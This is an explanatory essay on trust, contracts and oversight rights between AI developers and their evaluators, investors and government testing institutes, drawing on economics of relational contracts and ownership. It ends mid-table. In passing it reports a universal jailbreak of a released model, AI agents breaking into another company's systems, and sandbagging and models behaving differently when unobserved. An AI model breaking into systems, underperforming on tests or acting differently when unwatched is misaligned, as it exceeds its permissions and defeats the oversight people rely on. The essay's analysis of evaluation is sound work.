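# Trust and Formal Oversight Rights in AI Safety Collaboration

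## Who collaborates on AI safety, and what trust and oversight rights mean

Companies that develop advanced AI systems do part of their safety work with other organisations. Investors finance the development and want some say in it. Rival laboratories test one another's models, specialist evaluators check the models for dangerous abilities, and government institutes run their own tests, often before release. Most of these partners cannot compel the developer to do anything. When a developer declares its model safe, partners who can neither see inside the model nor stop its release have to decide what they can rely on.

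The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 put the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, in roughly this position. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built safeguards to stop ordinary users from using the model's considerable hacking abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats such safeguards generally, within six hours. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The fix may well have worked, but AISI could not properly test the final version and had no independent way to tell. OpenAI had no obligation to heed AISI in any case.

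### Five arrangements

The best-known pairing of an investor and a developer is Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI develops and controls the models, and Microsoft has a licence to use them through 2032, which became non-exclusive when the companies amended their agreement in April 2026, as Microsoft announced. Microsoft bears a large financial risk through its stake in OpenAI, which The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) put at $135 billion. Neither company can leave quickly, since OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 and Microsoft's investment is held in OpenAI stock. Both now have more freedom to work independently, though. OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider, and under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published the previous October, Microsoft may pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that outperforms people at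 most valuable work) without OpenAI.

Two rival laboratories have much less binding them. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up from Anthropic's side. Each company kept its own models and gave the other access through its API, the interface through which outside programmers send requests to a model, with some of the surrounding safety filters relaxed. The companies exchanged results before publishing to make serious misunderstandings less likely. Each risked its reputation on a competitor's tests, and either could have stopped at any time. Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models* reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's commercial access to its Claude models that same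 summer for a breach of its terms of service, but said that access for safety evaluations would continue.

When an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, the developer holds the model and chooses the evaluator. Much of the risk falls on people who belong to neither organisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and California's attorney general has since called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator can reject bad terms, but then it loses the access its work depends on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five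 business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary.

Government institutes test on similar terms, with more prestige and sometimes better access. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. The developer still holds the model, but the government carries part of the risk because it has to deal with the consequences if a model helps someone mount a serious attack. The agreements are voluntary and the centre lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so either side can withdraw. Developers also have to trust the institute. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November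 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

Finally, several developers may use one testing contractor. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, comes close to this. Six of its employees have access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and it is also one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. Each developer keeps its own model, but the contractor's staff learn confidential information about direct competitors. A leak could harm the developers, and Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers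 could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One flawed method could also miss the same danger at several companies, which is a risk for everyone who relies on the contractor's findings. A shared contractor is probably harder to pressure than one with a single client, because its work elsewhere can continue if one developer drops out.

### Calculative trust and goodwill trust

In all five arrangements, someone relies on conduct they cannot enforce. Puranam and Vanneste (2009), in *Trust and Governance*, a theoretical paper on business partnerships, define trust as the expectation that a partner "will not behave opportunistically, even when such behavior cannot be detected by the victim". Opportunism here means exploiting the other side for gain, for instance by holding back a bad test result to keep a launch date. The clause about detection makes the definition demanding, because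 most people would expect a partner to behave while being watched.

Relational trust is the expectation that a partner will not exploit you even where you could not prevent it. It grows through the parties' dealings with each other, which, according to research cited by Puranam and Vanneste, give each side a chance to judge the other's motives and predict what it will do next. Relational trust takes two forms, depending on whether a party that could not prevent exploitation could still find out about it afterwards.

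Calculative trust means relying on a partner because it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose a developer would gain *g* by concealing a problem but lose *L* in reputation and future business if its partner noticed, which would happen with probability *p*. The developer does better to be honest as long as *pL* is greater than *g*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 100, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeds one in ten. A larger penalty helps only if someone has a real chance of noticing. The theory of repeated dealings, in which partners behave well now to keep future business, rests on this comparison.

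Goodwill trust is reliance on a partner's character or values, and people who have it expect the partner not to cheat even when no one would notice. In the inequality above, it covers the cases where *p* is close to zero. Puranam and Vanneste reserve the word "trust" for something close to this. They note that cooperation based on reputation or the value of future business may be better called "assurance", and that their argument applies best to trust that grew out of a shared past.

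A developer that promptly hands over its test results for three years may do so out of conviction or because it expects its partner to find out if it doesn't, and an outsider would see the same record either way. The motives lead to different conduct only once the partner can no longer check, and by then the partner can't see the difference. Goodwill also tends to depend on particular people, who may leave. CAISI lost a director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job.

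### Oversight rights and ownership

A formal oversight right, unlike a promise, is an enforceable power to see information, to veto or stop an action, to publish findings, or to leave on stated terms. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. When the company announced the actual programme in November, safety researchers complained that it fell far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A public pledge like Altman's gives an evaluator little to enforce. METR had drawn the distinction between informal cooperation and formal rights some years earlier. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI informal and said that it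 still lacked "formal arrangements and access commitments".

Information rights let the holder see material such as training data, internal test results, incident records or the model itself. These rights nearly always have limits. METR's access at Anthropic, for example, excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

Decision rights let the holder approve, delay or stop something. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could at first only make recommendations, but gained the authority to delay launches in September 2024. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases. The qualifier is reasonable, because the power to halt a release protects people only if its holder is willing to use it.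 Outside testers rarely have this power.

Publication rights determine who may tell the public what. Some evaluators at Anthropic need the company's approval before they publish, but METR does not. The usual limit is a redaction right, which lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from an evaluator's report. Publication may be the strongest means of influence for an outsider with no decision right, because it lets customers, legislators and courts react.

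Exit rights determine what each side keeps and owes when it leaves. Almost anyone can stop cooperating, so the value of an exit right depends on its terms. An evaluator that may resign but may not say why has a weak exit right. Microsoft negotiated a much stronger position, with a licence that lasts through 2032 even as the partnership loosens.

Ownership matters because no list of rights covers everything that can happen. Suppose an agreement gives an evaluator 30 days with each new model before public release, and the developer then wants to use a model internally for six months without releasing it. If no clause covers internal use, the developer decides, because it owns the model. Economists call this residual control, the owner's power to decide everything about an asset that no contract or law has settled.

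Owning more of a company doesn't always bring more formal control over it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of its for-profit arm and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. Yet according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation therefore chooses who settles the open questions, despite its slightly smaller stake. Even that may not give it real authority, meaning actual influence over a decision, which usually lies with whoever has the information.

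### What a party may be unable to verify

OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.5 contained three separate claims. The first, about OpenAI's actions, was that it had put the improved safeguards into the version it released. The second, about what OpenAI knew, was that its testers had reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed. The third, about the AI system itself, was that a skilled attacker could no longer get at the dangerous abilities. An outsider may be unable to check any of these claims, but the reasons and remedies differ.

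A partner's conduct usually leaves traces. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and OpenAI's technical staff reportedly used Claude's coding tools in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic could act on that only after learning of it. Logs and access records can reveal such conduct, so a good information right is very useful here. Calculative trust also has some basis, because a partner that cheats may well be caught.

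A partner's knowledge is harder to discover. It includes unpublished test results and the doubts of the staff who ran the tests. Even an evaluator who hears of such doubts may be unable to publish them. Apollo Research, another of the organisations working inside OpenAI, describes its terms in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but it could still know something that it cannot show to anyone else. For the purposes of a contract, a fact is verifiable only if a party can demonstrate it to an outsider such as a court or an expert panel. Rights that depend on unverifiable facts are difficult to enforce, even when carefully drafted.

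Even the partner may not know what its AI can do. Finding out takes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and a low score may only mean that the testers did this badly. Bowman and colleagues could not run tests on OpenAI's models that depended on reading the models' private reasoning, and they avoided precise comparisons with Claude partly because they had better access to their own models and more experience with them. A low score can also come from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model or by the party presenting it. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models now notice so much about their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. Trust in a partner's character protects against concealment but not against error, because an honest partner can still pass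 on a mistaken result.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once depended on an unverifiable fact, whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A clause could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once that happened, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had (Fortune, 2025). The companies first assigned verification to an independent expert panel. Six months later they dropped the clause and made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. Partners can remove an unverifiable fact from a commercial agreement this way, but doing so achieves less for safety, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous whether or not any payment depends on it.

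### Four positions

People who study or negotiate such partnerships disagree about what an outsider should rely on, and they hold roughly four positions. The most optimistic is that trust can be enough, because partners with a good history and much future business to lose will behave well without anyone holding power over them. Others want enforceable rights, or outright ownership, because a partner may stop behaving well if the temptation is large enough. A third group thinks trust and rights work only together, because trust covers what every contract leaves out and rights limit the damage when trust is misplaced. The fourth position is that trust and rights both need independent checks, technical or required by law, because an outsider cannot learn from either what an AI system can do.

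## The case for relying on trust

Companies that buy from each other year after year often have enforceable contracts, yet when something goes wrong they tend to talk it through rather than turn to their lawyers. Defenders of relying on trust argue that if it works in commerce, it may also work between AI developers and the organisations that test or finance them.

### Businesses that seldom used their contracts

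The classic evidence comes from American manufacturers. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery, while none made food, textiles or petroleum products. Macaulay warned that his sample might be considerably biased.

The companies he studied planned some deals very closely, especially large or unusual ones, but many others rested on a brief letter or a handshake. Even when the two sides exchanged forms, they often agreed on less than the forms suggested. A buyer would send an order with its own terms printed on the back, the seller would reply with a form that contradicted them, and both would file the papers and go ahead with the deal. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents he interviewed said this happened frequently.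 One packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders from four years and found that in 59.5% to 75% of them, the two sides had agreed on no terms or had formed no contract.

Companies relied on the law even less once a deal was under way. A buyer who cancelled an order legally owed the seller its lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had ever been involved in a contract case that went through trial. In the federal district courts, private contract disputes made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil suits filed in the 1961 fiscal year, or just under 5%.

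Macaulay argued that other pressures served the same purpose as the law. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Sellers wanted repeat orders and knew unhappy buyers talked to other buyers at trade meetings and country clubs. Some large customers sent "report cards" on each supplier to the supplier's top management. A lawsuit looked unattractive because it usually ended the relationship and might not bring in much money even if the company won.

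Trust suited these businesses because buyers could usually test whether a product was what they had ordered, and could protect themselves against a bad supplier by taking out insurance or using a second supplier. Macaulay thought companies would turn to careful contracts where the work was complex and long-lasting, or where a failure could do great damage. He expected airlines, for example, to demand enforceable obligations from aircraft makers. An organisation relying on a developer's word about a dangerous AI model is more like the airline than a buyer of cardboard boxes.

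### Social ties and repeated alliances

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued more generally, in his 1985 article *Economic Action and Social Structure*, that people do business within networks of personal relationships, and that these relationships prevent cheating more effectively than contracts or a general sense of morality. Someone who has dealt with a partner before has cheaper and more detailed information about it than a stranger could supply. The partner wants to keep the business, and over time both sides come to expect decent behaviour from each other. But Granovetter also recognised that the more fully you trust someone, the more they stand to gain by betraying you, which is why embezzlers tend to be trusted employees.

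AI safety is a small field where many people know each other, and some, like Collin Burns, move between the laboratories and the organizations that test them. These connections may help an evaluator judge whom to believe at a laboratory, but they may also make it awkward to publish something damaging about former colleagues.

If familiarity can replace formal control, companies that have worked together before should need less of it. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, tested this on alliances that companies in several industries formed between 1970 and 1989. In some alliances, one partner buys shares in the other or both own a joint company. Economists had treated this shared equity as protection against cheating because it gives a partner a say in decisions and a stake in the other side's success. Gulati found strong evidence that repeated alliances between the same two partners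 were less likely than other alliances to use equity.

Gulati attributed repeat partners' lower use of equity to trust, but they may also have learned to write better contracts, or the pairs that ally again may be those whose projects were easy to manage. Puranam and Vanneste likewise caution that the number of past dealings is a problematic proxy for trust. Gulati also found some support for the economists' view that alliances with shared research and development tend to use equity. In AI partnerships, a shared history would therefore favor less use of equity, while joint research would favor more. Microsoft and OpenAI have both a long shared history and a large equity tie.

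Familiarity also takes time to produce trust. Gulati and Sytch (2008), in *Does familiarity breed trust?*, studied the relationships between two large American carmakers and their suppliers and found an early period of ambivalence, so trust did not grow steadily with each year of contact. Most arrangements between AI developers and outside evaluators are a few years old, and some began in 2026, so they may still be in that early period.

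### Agreements that depend on the future

Economists have a version of this argument that does not depend on friendship. A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) describes such agreements as widespread both within and between companies. In 2003, Jonathan Levin developed a general theory of how they can motivate people. In both accounts, a promise that no court will enforce is credible only if the party making it would lose more by ending the relationship than by keeping the promise.

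A simple model shows what relying on trust requires. Suppose a developer and an evaluator deal with each other once a quarter. Each quarter of cooperation is worth *v* more to the developer than what it could get without the evaluator. The developer can also cheat, perhaps by hiding a bad test result, for a one-time gain of *g*. The evaluator notices with probability *p* and, if it does, ends the relationship for good. The developer values a benefit next quarter at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today.

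If the relationship survives, the developer gets *v* next period, which is worth *dv* now. The *v* after that is worth *d*²*v* now, and so on. The whole future of the relationship is therefore worth

*dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* + … = *dv*/(1 − *d*).

Cheating destroys this only if the evaluator notices, so the expected loss is *p* times that amount. The developer does at least as well by cooperating as long as

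*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · *v*/(1 − *d*).

This condition is the earlier comparison between the gain from cheating and the expected loss, with the size of the loss worked out. It also deters a developer that plans to cheat every period until someone catches it.

If *v* = 10, *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 40, the future of the relationship is worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90. If the evaluator always notices cheating, the developer would lose 90 to gain 40, so it cooperates. If the evaluator notices only 40% of the time, the expected loss falls to 36, so the developer cheats. The break-even detection rate is about 44%. Patience matters as much as detection. With *d* = 0.7, the future is worth only about 23, so the developer cheats for a gain of 40 even though it is certain to be caught. With certain detection, *d* must be at least 0.8 for the developer to cooperate.

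The model supports the case for trust better than an appeal to good character does. It explains why Macaulay's manufacturers behaved well. They expected many more orders and could usually tell when a delivery was bad. It also explains his main exception. Car dealers who had lost their franchises did sue the manufacturers, because they had no future business left to protect.

Formal arrangements still matter in this theory. Baker and his co-authors show that ownership changes each side's temptation to break an informal agreement, so companies can choose who owns what to make their promises credible. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, for instance, is a formal right, but because it has years left to run, it also prolongs the period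 in which the two companies need each other's cooperation.

### What a race does to the condition

Competition between AI developers could change every term in the inequality. The discount factor *d* reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. If a developer with a *d* of 0.9 comes to believe that the partnership has a 22% chance each period of ending for some other reason, it will behave as if *d* were about 0.7, the value at which cooperation failed above. A race creates many such reasons. A rival may overtake the developer, a merger may change who is in charge, or the developer may expect to build systems so capable that it no longer needs its present partners.

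A known end date would be worse. If both sides know which period will be their last, the prospect of future business can't deter cheating in that period. Since both expect the relationship to break down then, they have nothing to protect in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Informal cooperation therefore works best when nobody knows when it will end. A developer convinced that the race will be over in two years has less reason to keep its promises than one that expects to sell models for decades.

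The gain *g* is larger when a short lead is more valuable. Hiding a problem might save a developer a month's delay, and that month matters more if customers and investors favor whoever releases first. In the example, cooperation fails even with perfect detection if the gain is above 90. A developer that believed the first company to build AGI would dominate its industry could easily expect a gain that large.

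Competition can also reduce *v* by giving each partner alternatives. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI each have less to lose from a break since they loosened their agreement, though an outsider may misjudge how much less. Suppose cooperation brings a developer 10 each period, but it could get 6 elsewhere. Only 4 depends on the relationship, so the relationship's future is worth 36 to the developer rather than 90. A gain of 40 would then be enough to tempt it to break the relationship, but a partner that did not know about the alternative would think it safely committed. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a similar case, in which only the paying party knows what it could get elsewhere. If that party has the bargaining power, it has an incentive to understate its alternatives to make its promises more persuasive, and then to break those promises.

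Here *p* must be the probability that an evaluator both notices cheating and is willing to walk away over it. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access may let cheating pass. SecureBio got less time with Astra than it had agreed to, but refusing to test the model would have left it with no time at all.

Reputation is the defenders' best reply to these worries. A developer that cheats one evaluator may also lose the confidence of other evaluators, customers and governments. If three more partners, each worth as much to the developer as the first, would also leave on hearing the news, the potential loss would rise from 90 to 360. Even a 40% chance of detection would then deter cheating, because the expected loss would be 144 against a gain of 40. This deterrent depends on news spreading among partners, as it did among Macaulay's purchasing agents, and an evaluator bound by strict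 confidentiality cannot warn the others.

### What formal agreements cost

Trust is also valuable because contracts can cover only events that someone foresaw. A testing agreement from a few years ago that covered a chatbot's answers to dangerous questions would probably not have covered a group of AI agents breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Partners who trust each other can respond to something new straight away, whereas partners who don't may first argue over who will bear the cost. Puranam and Vanneste list this ability to adapt as one of the main benefits of trust, along with protection against cheating. They credit formal arrangements with both benefits too, so the case for trust is clearest where the agreement has a gap.

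Writing the agreement also takes time. Macaulay describes companies exchanging letters about an unlikely event until one of them lost the sale. Safety testers often get only a few days with a model before its release, and a week spent negotiating one clause could use up the whole testing period. A standard agreement, signed once and reused for each model, would avoid much of this delay, although someone would still have to revise it as the technology changed.

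Some of the businesspeople in Macaulay's study also complained that a detailed contract gets you only what it specifies. In safety work, the most useful information may be something nobody thought to ask for. An evaluator with a right to ten listed documents will receive those ten, but an engineer might also tell a trusted evaluator that one of the tests behaved strangely last week.

An engineer may keep quiet about a doubt if the remark could end up in court. If a contract makes a developer liable for failing to report known dangers, its lawyers have a reason to tell staff to put fewer doubts in writing and to speak to evaluators only with a lawyer present. The argument is plausible, but Macaulay offers little direct support for it beyond his observation that many executives disliked the prospect of being cross-examined in public. It also counts more against liability for what people disclose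 than against rights in general. A contract could give an evaluator access to staff while barring the use of their statements in a lawsuit.

The most surprising claim is that a binding contract can stop trust from forming. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes experiments that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002 to test this. One participant received $8 and could either keep it, which ended the game, or pass it to a second participant, which tripled it to $24. The second participant could then return half ($12) or only $4. Someone who cares only about their average winnings should pass the money if they think the chance of getting half back is above 50%.

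The participants played four rounds. Some learned that the second person had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the second person had rejected it. Others played without a contract throughout. All first movers passed the money while the contract was in place, but only about 40% did once it was gone. In the group that never had a contract, about 86% passed the money at the start, with no similar drop in the third round.

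Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people who are treated fairly under a contract credit the contract. They learn nothing about their partner's character, so they have little basis for trust once the contract is gone. Participants without a contract had taken a risk and seen how their partners responded. An evaluator that receives every document it has a legal right to see may likewise learn little about how the developer would behave without that obligation.

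However, the fall to 40% probably exaggerates the effect. The first movers knew that their partner had just turned down a contract it had previously accepted, and could reasonably take this as a warning that it meant to keep the $20. Some of the drop may therefore reflect suspicion about the refusal rather than the effect of the earlier rounds. A partner whose contract had simply expired might have kept more trust. The stakes were also far smaller than those of an AI release.

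Similarly, *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing body of studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. But the question remains open. Robbins (2016) contrasts this work with an equally influential school in economics and political science that regards such constraints as an effective way to establish trust. Studies that pool results from many business alliances offer a broader test than any single experiment.

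Malhotra and Murnighan suggest getting round the problem with non-binding agreements, which make expectations clear and still leave room for each side to show good faith. An experiment by Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, supports the idea. Participants could make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do what was best for both players jointly, and in three of the games a handshake alone did at least as well as any other contract. This suggests that AI developers and evaluators may benefit from clearly stating what each expects, even if the statement is not legally enforceable.

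### What goodwill adds

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still object that it describes self-interest rather than trust. The manufacturers wanted repeat orders, and the developer in the model cooperates only while it would lose more than it gains by cheating. If calculation explains the good behaviour, then talk of trust adds nothing, and the behaviour will stop when cheating becomes the better option.

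Goodwill trust answers the objection only if some partners dislike cheating for its own sake. Kessler and Leider make an assumption of this kind, namely that people feel worse off when they break the norms an agreement has set. Call that discomfort *m*, measured in the same units as the gain. The condition for cooperation becomes

*g* ≤ *m* + *p* · *d* · *v*/(1 − *d*).

In the example with a 40% chance of detection, the expected loss was 36 and the gain 40, so an *m* of 4 would restore cooperation. Modest goodwill can therefore make a difference when detection is fairly good. If cheating is undetectable, the expected loss is zero and *m* has to cover the full 40, so goodwill has to be strongest where the partner has no other protection.

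It is harder to say whether a partner could ever observe *m*, because a good record under tight checks is consistent with both real scruples and mere calculation. Suppose an evaluator thinks the two motives are equally likely. Suppose also that the checks failed for a month, the developer knew it, and a later audit reconstructed what happened. If a calculating developer would cheat in nine such months out of ten and a scrupulous one never would, an honest month raises the evaluator's confidence that the developer is scrupulous from 50% to about 91%.

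Such occasions arise when monitoring breaks down and investigators later recover the records, or when a developer volunteers bad news that its partner would never have found. Most apparent signs of goodwill are weaker evidence. Anthropic may have acted on principle when it said OpenAI could continue safety testing after losing commercial access. But the commitment was public, and breaking it would have hurt Anthropic's reputation, so self-interest explains the decision equally well.

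The person judging a partner's trustworthiness may not be impartial either. Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal acts of irrational trust*, observe that people sometimes trust suddenly and to a degree that looks unwise, whereas standard accounts describe trust as building in small steps. They argue that people who depend on a partner have a motive to see that partner as trustworthy. An evaluator who needs a developer's cooperation is in that position, as is an investor who has already put billions into the developer.

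Even well-founded confidence may not carry over to larger temptations. A developer that reports an embarrassing but minor flaw it could have hidden has shown that its scruples outweigh a small gain. In the example, it may have shown that *m* is at least 4, but not that *m* is as high as 40. A calculating developer could even report minor flaws to build trust that it planned to exploit later. The evaluator would need to have seen the developer resist a temptation about as large as the one it now faces. Nobody has yet seen how a developer behaves when it believes that hiding one test result could win the race.

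## The case for contractual rights and ownership

People who want enforceable rights can accept that most partners behave well. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) grants that most people keep their word most of the time without working out whether it benefits them. He was concerned with the exceptions, when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. A partner may then abandon the spirit of the agreement, and the other side needs more protection than the partner's good record.

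### Why contracts have gaps

Transaction cost economics, which Williamson helped to found, studies the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Every complex contract is incomplete because nobody can foresee everything. The gaps do little harm when both sides can easily go elsewhere, but they matter once someone has made an investment that loses value outside the relationship. Williamson calls this asset specificity. Many companies may compete for a contract at first, but after the winner has fitted its equipment and staff to one customer, neither can easily replace the other. An evaluator that spends six months building tests around one developer's internal tools would lose most of that work by leaving, so the developer can press it to accept worse terms at renewal.

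Williamson expected simple contracts to work well for standard goods. As companies come to depend more on each other, he expected them to prefer long-term contracts with safeguards and eventually common ownership, which lets a single boss settle disputes that two companies might take to court. By 2006, researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of his theory, and the results broadly supported it. But the theory mainly predicts which arrangements companies choose, so these results are weaker evidence that owning a developer would prevent an accident.

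A more basic limitation is that courts can act only on verifiable facts. Williamson notes that the arbiter must know the facts too, though economists often assume it is enough for the two parties to know them.

### What ownership adds

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked what a company gains by buying its supplier when it could sign a contract instead. They distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control over everything else. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells unexpectedly well, and the contract doesn't provide for a second run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

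*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates why ownership matters with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into the contract, the plant's owners find that coal with a high ash content is expensive to burn, but the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no cheap alternative. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant's owners foresee it, they may build midway between several mines and pay more for transport. Buying the mine in advance would solve the problem, since they could then order cleaner coal and replace a mine manager who refused to supply it.

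The purchase also gives the mine's manager less reason to look for better methods, because she now needs permission to try them and the new owner may take much of the gain. When a contract cannot specify effort, ownership should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more. An investor that took over an AI developer might protect its money but weaken the researchers' motivation to improve the model or its safeguards.

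Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership more narrowly, as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a rich customer, but only aboard one particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer. His share would be 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, so he splits the 240 only with the customer, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. Ownership of the yacht thus affects the chef's decision even though nobody owns the chef. Control over access to a model could similarly influence researchers whose work depends on it.

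Hart's work on prisons with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny comes closer to safety. Governments write detailed contracts with private prisons about food, hygiene and health care, but struggle to specify the quality of the guards or their use of force. A contractor can save money by hiring unqualified guards, while prisoners and the public bear the consequences. The three economists concluded that the case for private management was weak in maximum-security prisons and stronger where violence was a smaller concern and new ideas mattered more. An AI developer could likewise run every test listed in a contract but give the work to inexperienced staff, so someone who bears the harm would want control over more than which tests are run.

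Owning a company doesn't by itself give the owner information about it. Grossman and Hart assume that a company can arrange by contract any audit it could order as an owner, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the owner may sometimes have the right to audit by default. To learn what a model can do, an investor needs access to it and skilled testers. Buying the developer would make it easier to demand access, but the investor would still have to find the testers.

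An owner also can't convincingly promise to interfere only when interference is useful. Williamson points out that the owner controls the accounts and can shift profits or misreport events to suit itself. The same problem would arise if a developer bought its evaluator. The developer could promise to leave the testers alone, but they would have no independent company to support them if it broke the promise.

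### Weights, computing power, data and staff

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The owner of the weights normally has residual control over how the model is used, but weights are easy to copy, and the owner may not notice if a partner misuses its copy. A copy would let a safety partner test the model without the developer's daily cooperation, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the original.

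Computing power is easier to withhold. A cloud company could shut down a dangerous model by cutting off the developer's access to its machines. This would also stop the developer's harmless work, however, and a developer with several suppliers could move elsewhere. Large investors tend to combine several kinds of influence. The FTC, an American competition regulator, found that partnerships between big cloud companies and AI developers included large equity stakes, billions of dollars in cloud spending, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

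The law may decide who has residual control over data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three approaches to unforeseen uses. American law generally leaves the decision to the company holding the data, while European and Indian consent rules give it to the person the data describe. Some systems use an intermediary. So a developer can't always give an evaluator access to users' conversations, even if it wants to.

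Evaluators have their own assets to protect. *Going Headless?* (2026), which concerns specialist AI companies that depend on larger platforms, recommends that these companies or their customers keep control of the evidence, audit logs and decision rules that make their work trustworthy. An evaluator could also keep control of its test questions, which lose much of their value if a developer trains on them. But the evaluator may still have little control over test conditions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes a similar split on online platforms, where a user holds the account but the platform controls how an AI agent may act in it. A developer that provides access through its own interface can set the rate limits and filters unless the agreement specifies them.

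Ownership is least useful when the key asset is people who can leave. Hart observes that buying the coal mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise before following an order. In his similar example about lending, an investor lends $100 for a project that will return $120, but halfway through, the manager threatens to leave unless the investor reduces the debt. If the project is worthless without her and the two have equal bargaining power, they will reduce the debt to $60, so an investor who expects this won't lend.

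AI companies can acquire people without buying their employers. A January 2025 FTC staff report describes deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google reportedly hired leading staff from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively, and licensed the companies' technology. Staff can also pressure their own board by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's employees did after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Buyers have long tried to guard against departures. An earlier FTC study of smaller acquisitions by five technology companies found that more than 75% included clauses stopping founders and key employees from joining competitors. Such a clause may keep a researcher from joining a rival, but it can't make her work well for the new owner. Owning the weights therefore gives more control over the current model than over the next one, which staff still have to build.

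### The parts of an oversight clause

Most safety partners will never own a developer, so they have to negotiate specific rights. A usable right needs a trigger, someone to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and a remedy if the developer doesn't comply. The rights below are examples. In escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and hands it over when agreed conditions are met.

| Right | Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | Remedy |
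|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A training run begins or a serious incident occurs | The developer, subject to later checks of its logs | A court orders disclosure, and the release date moves back until the evaluator has the material |
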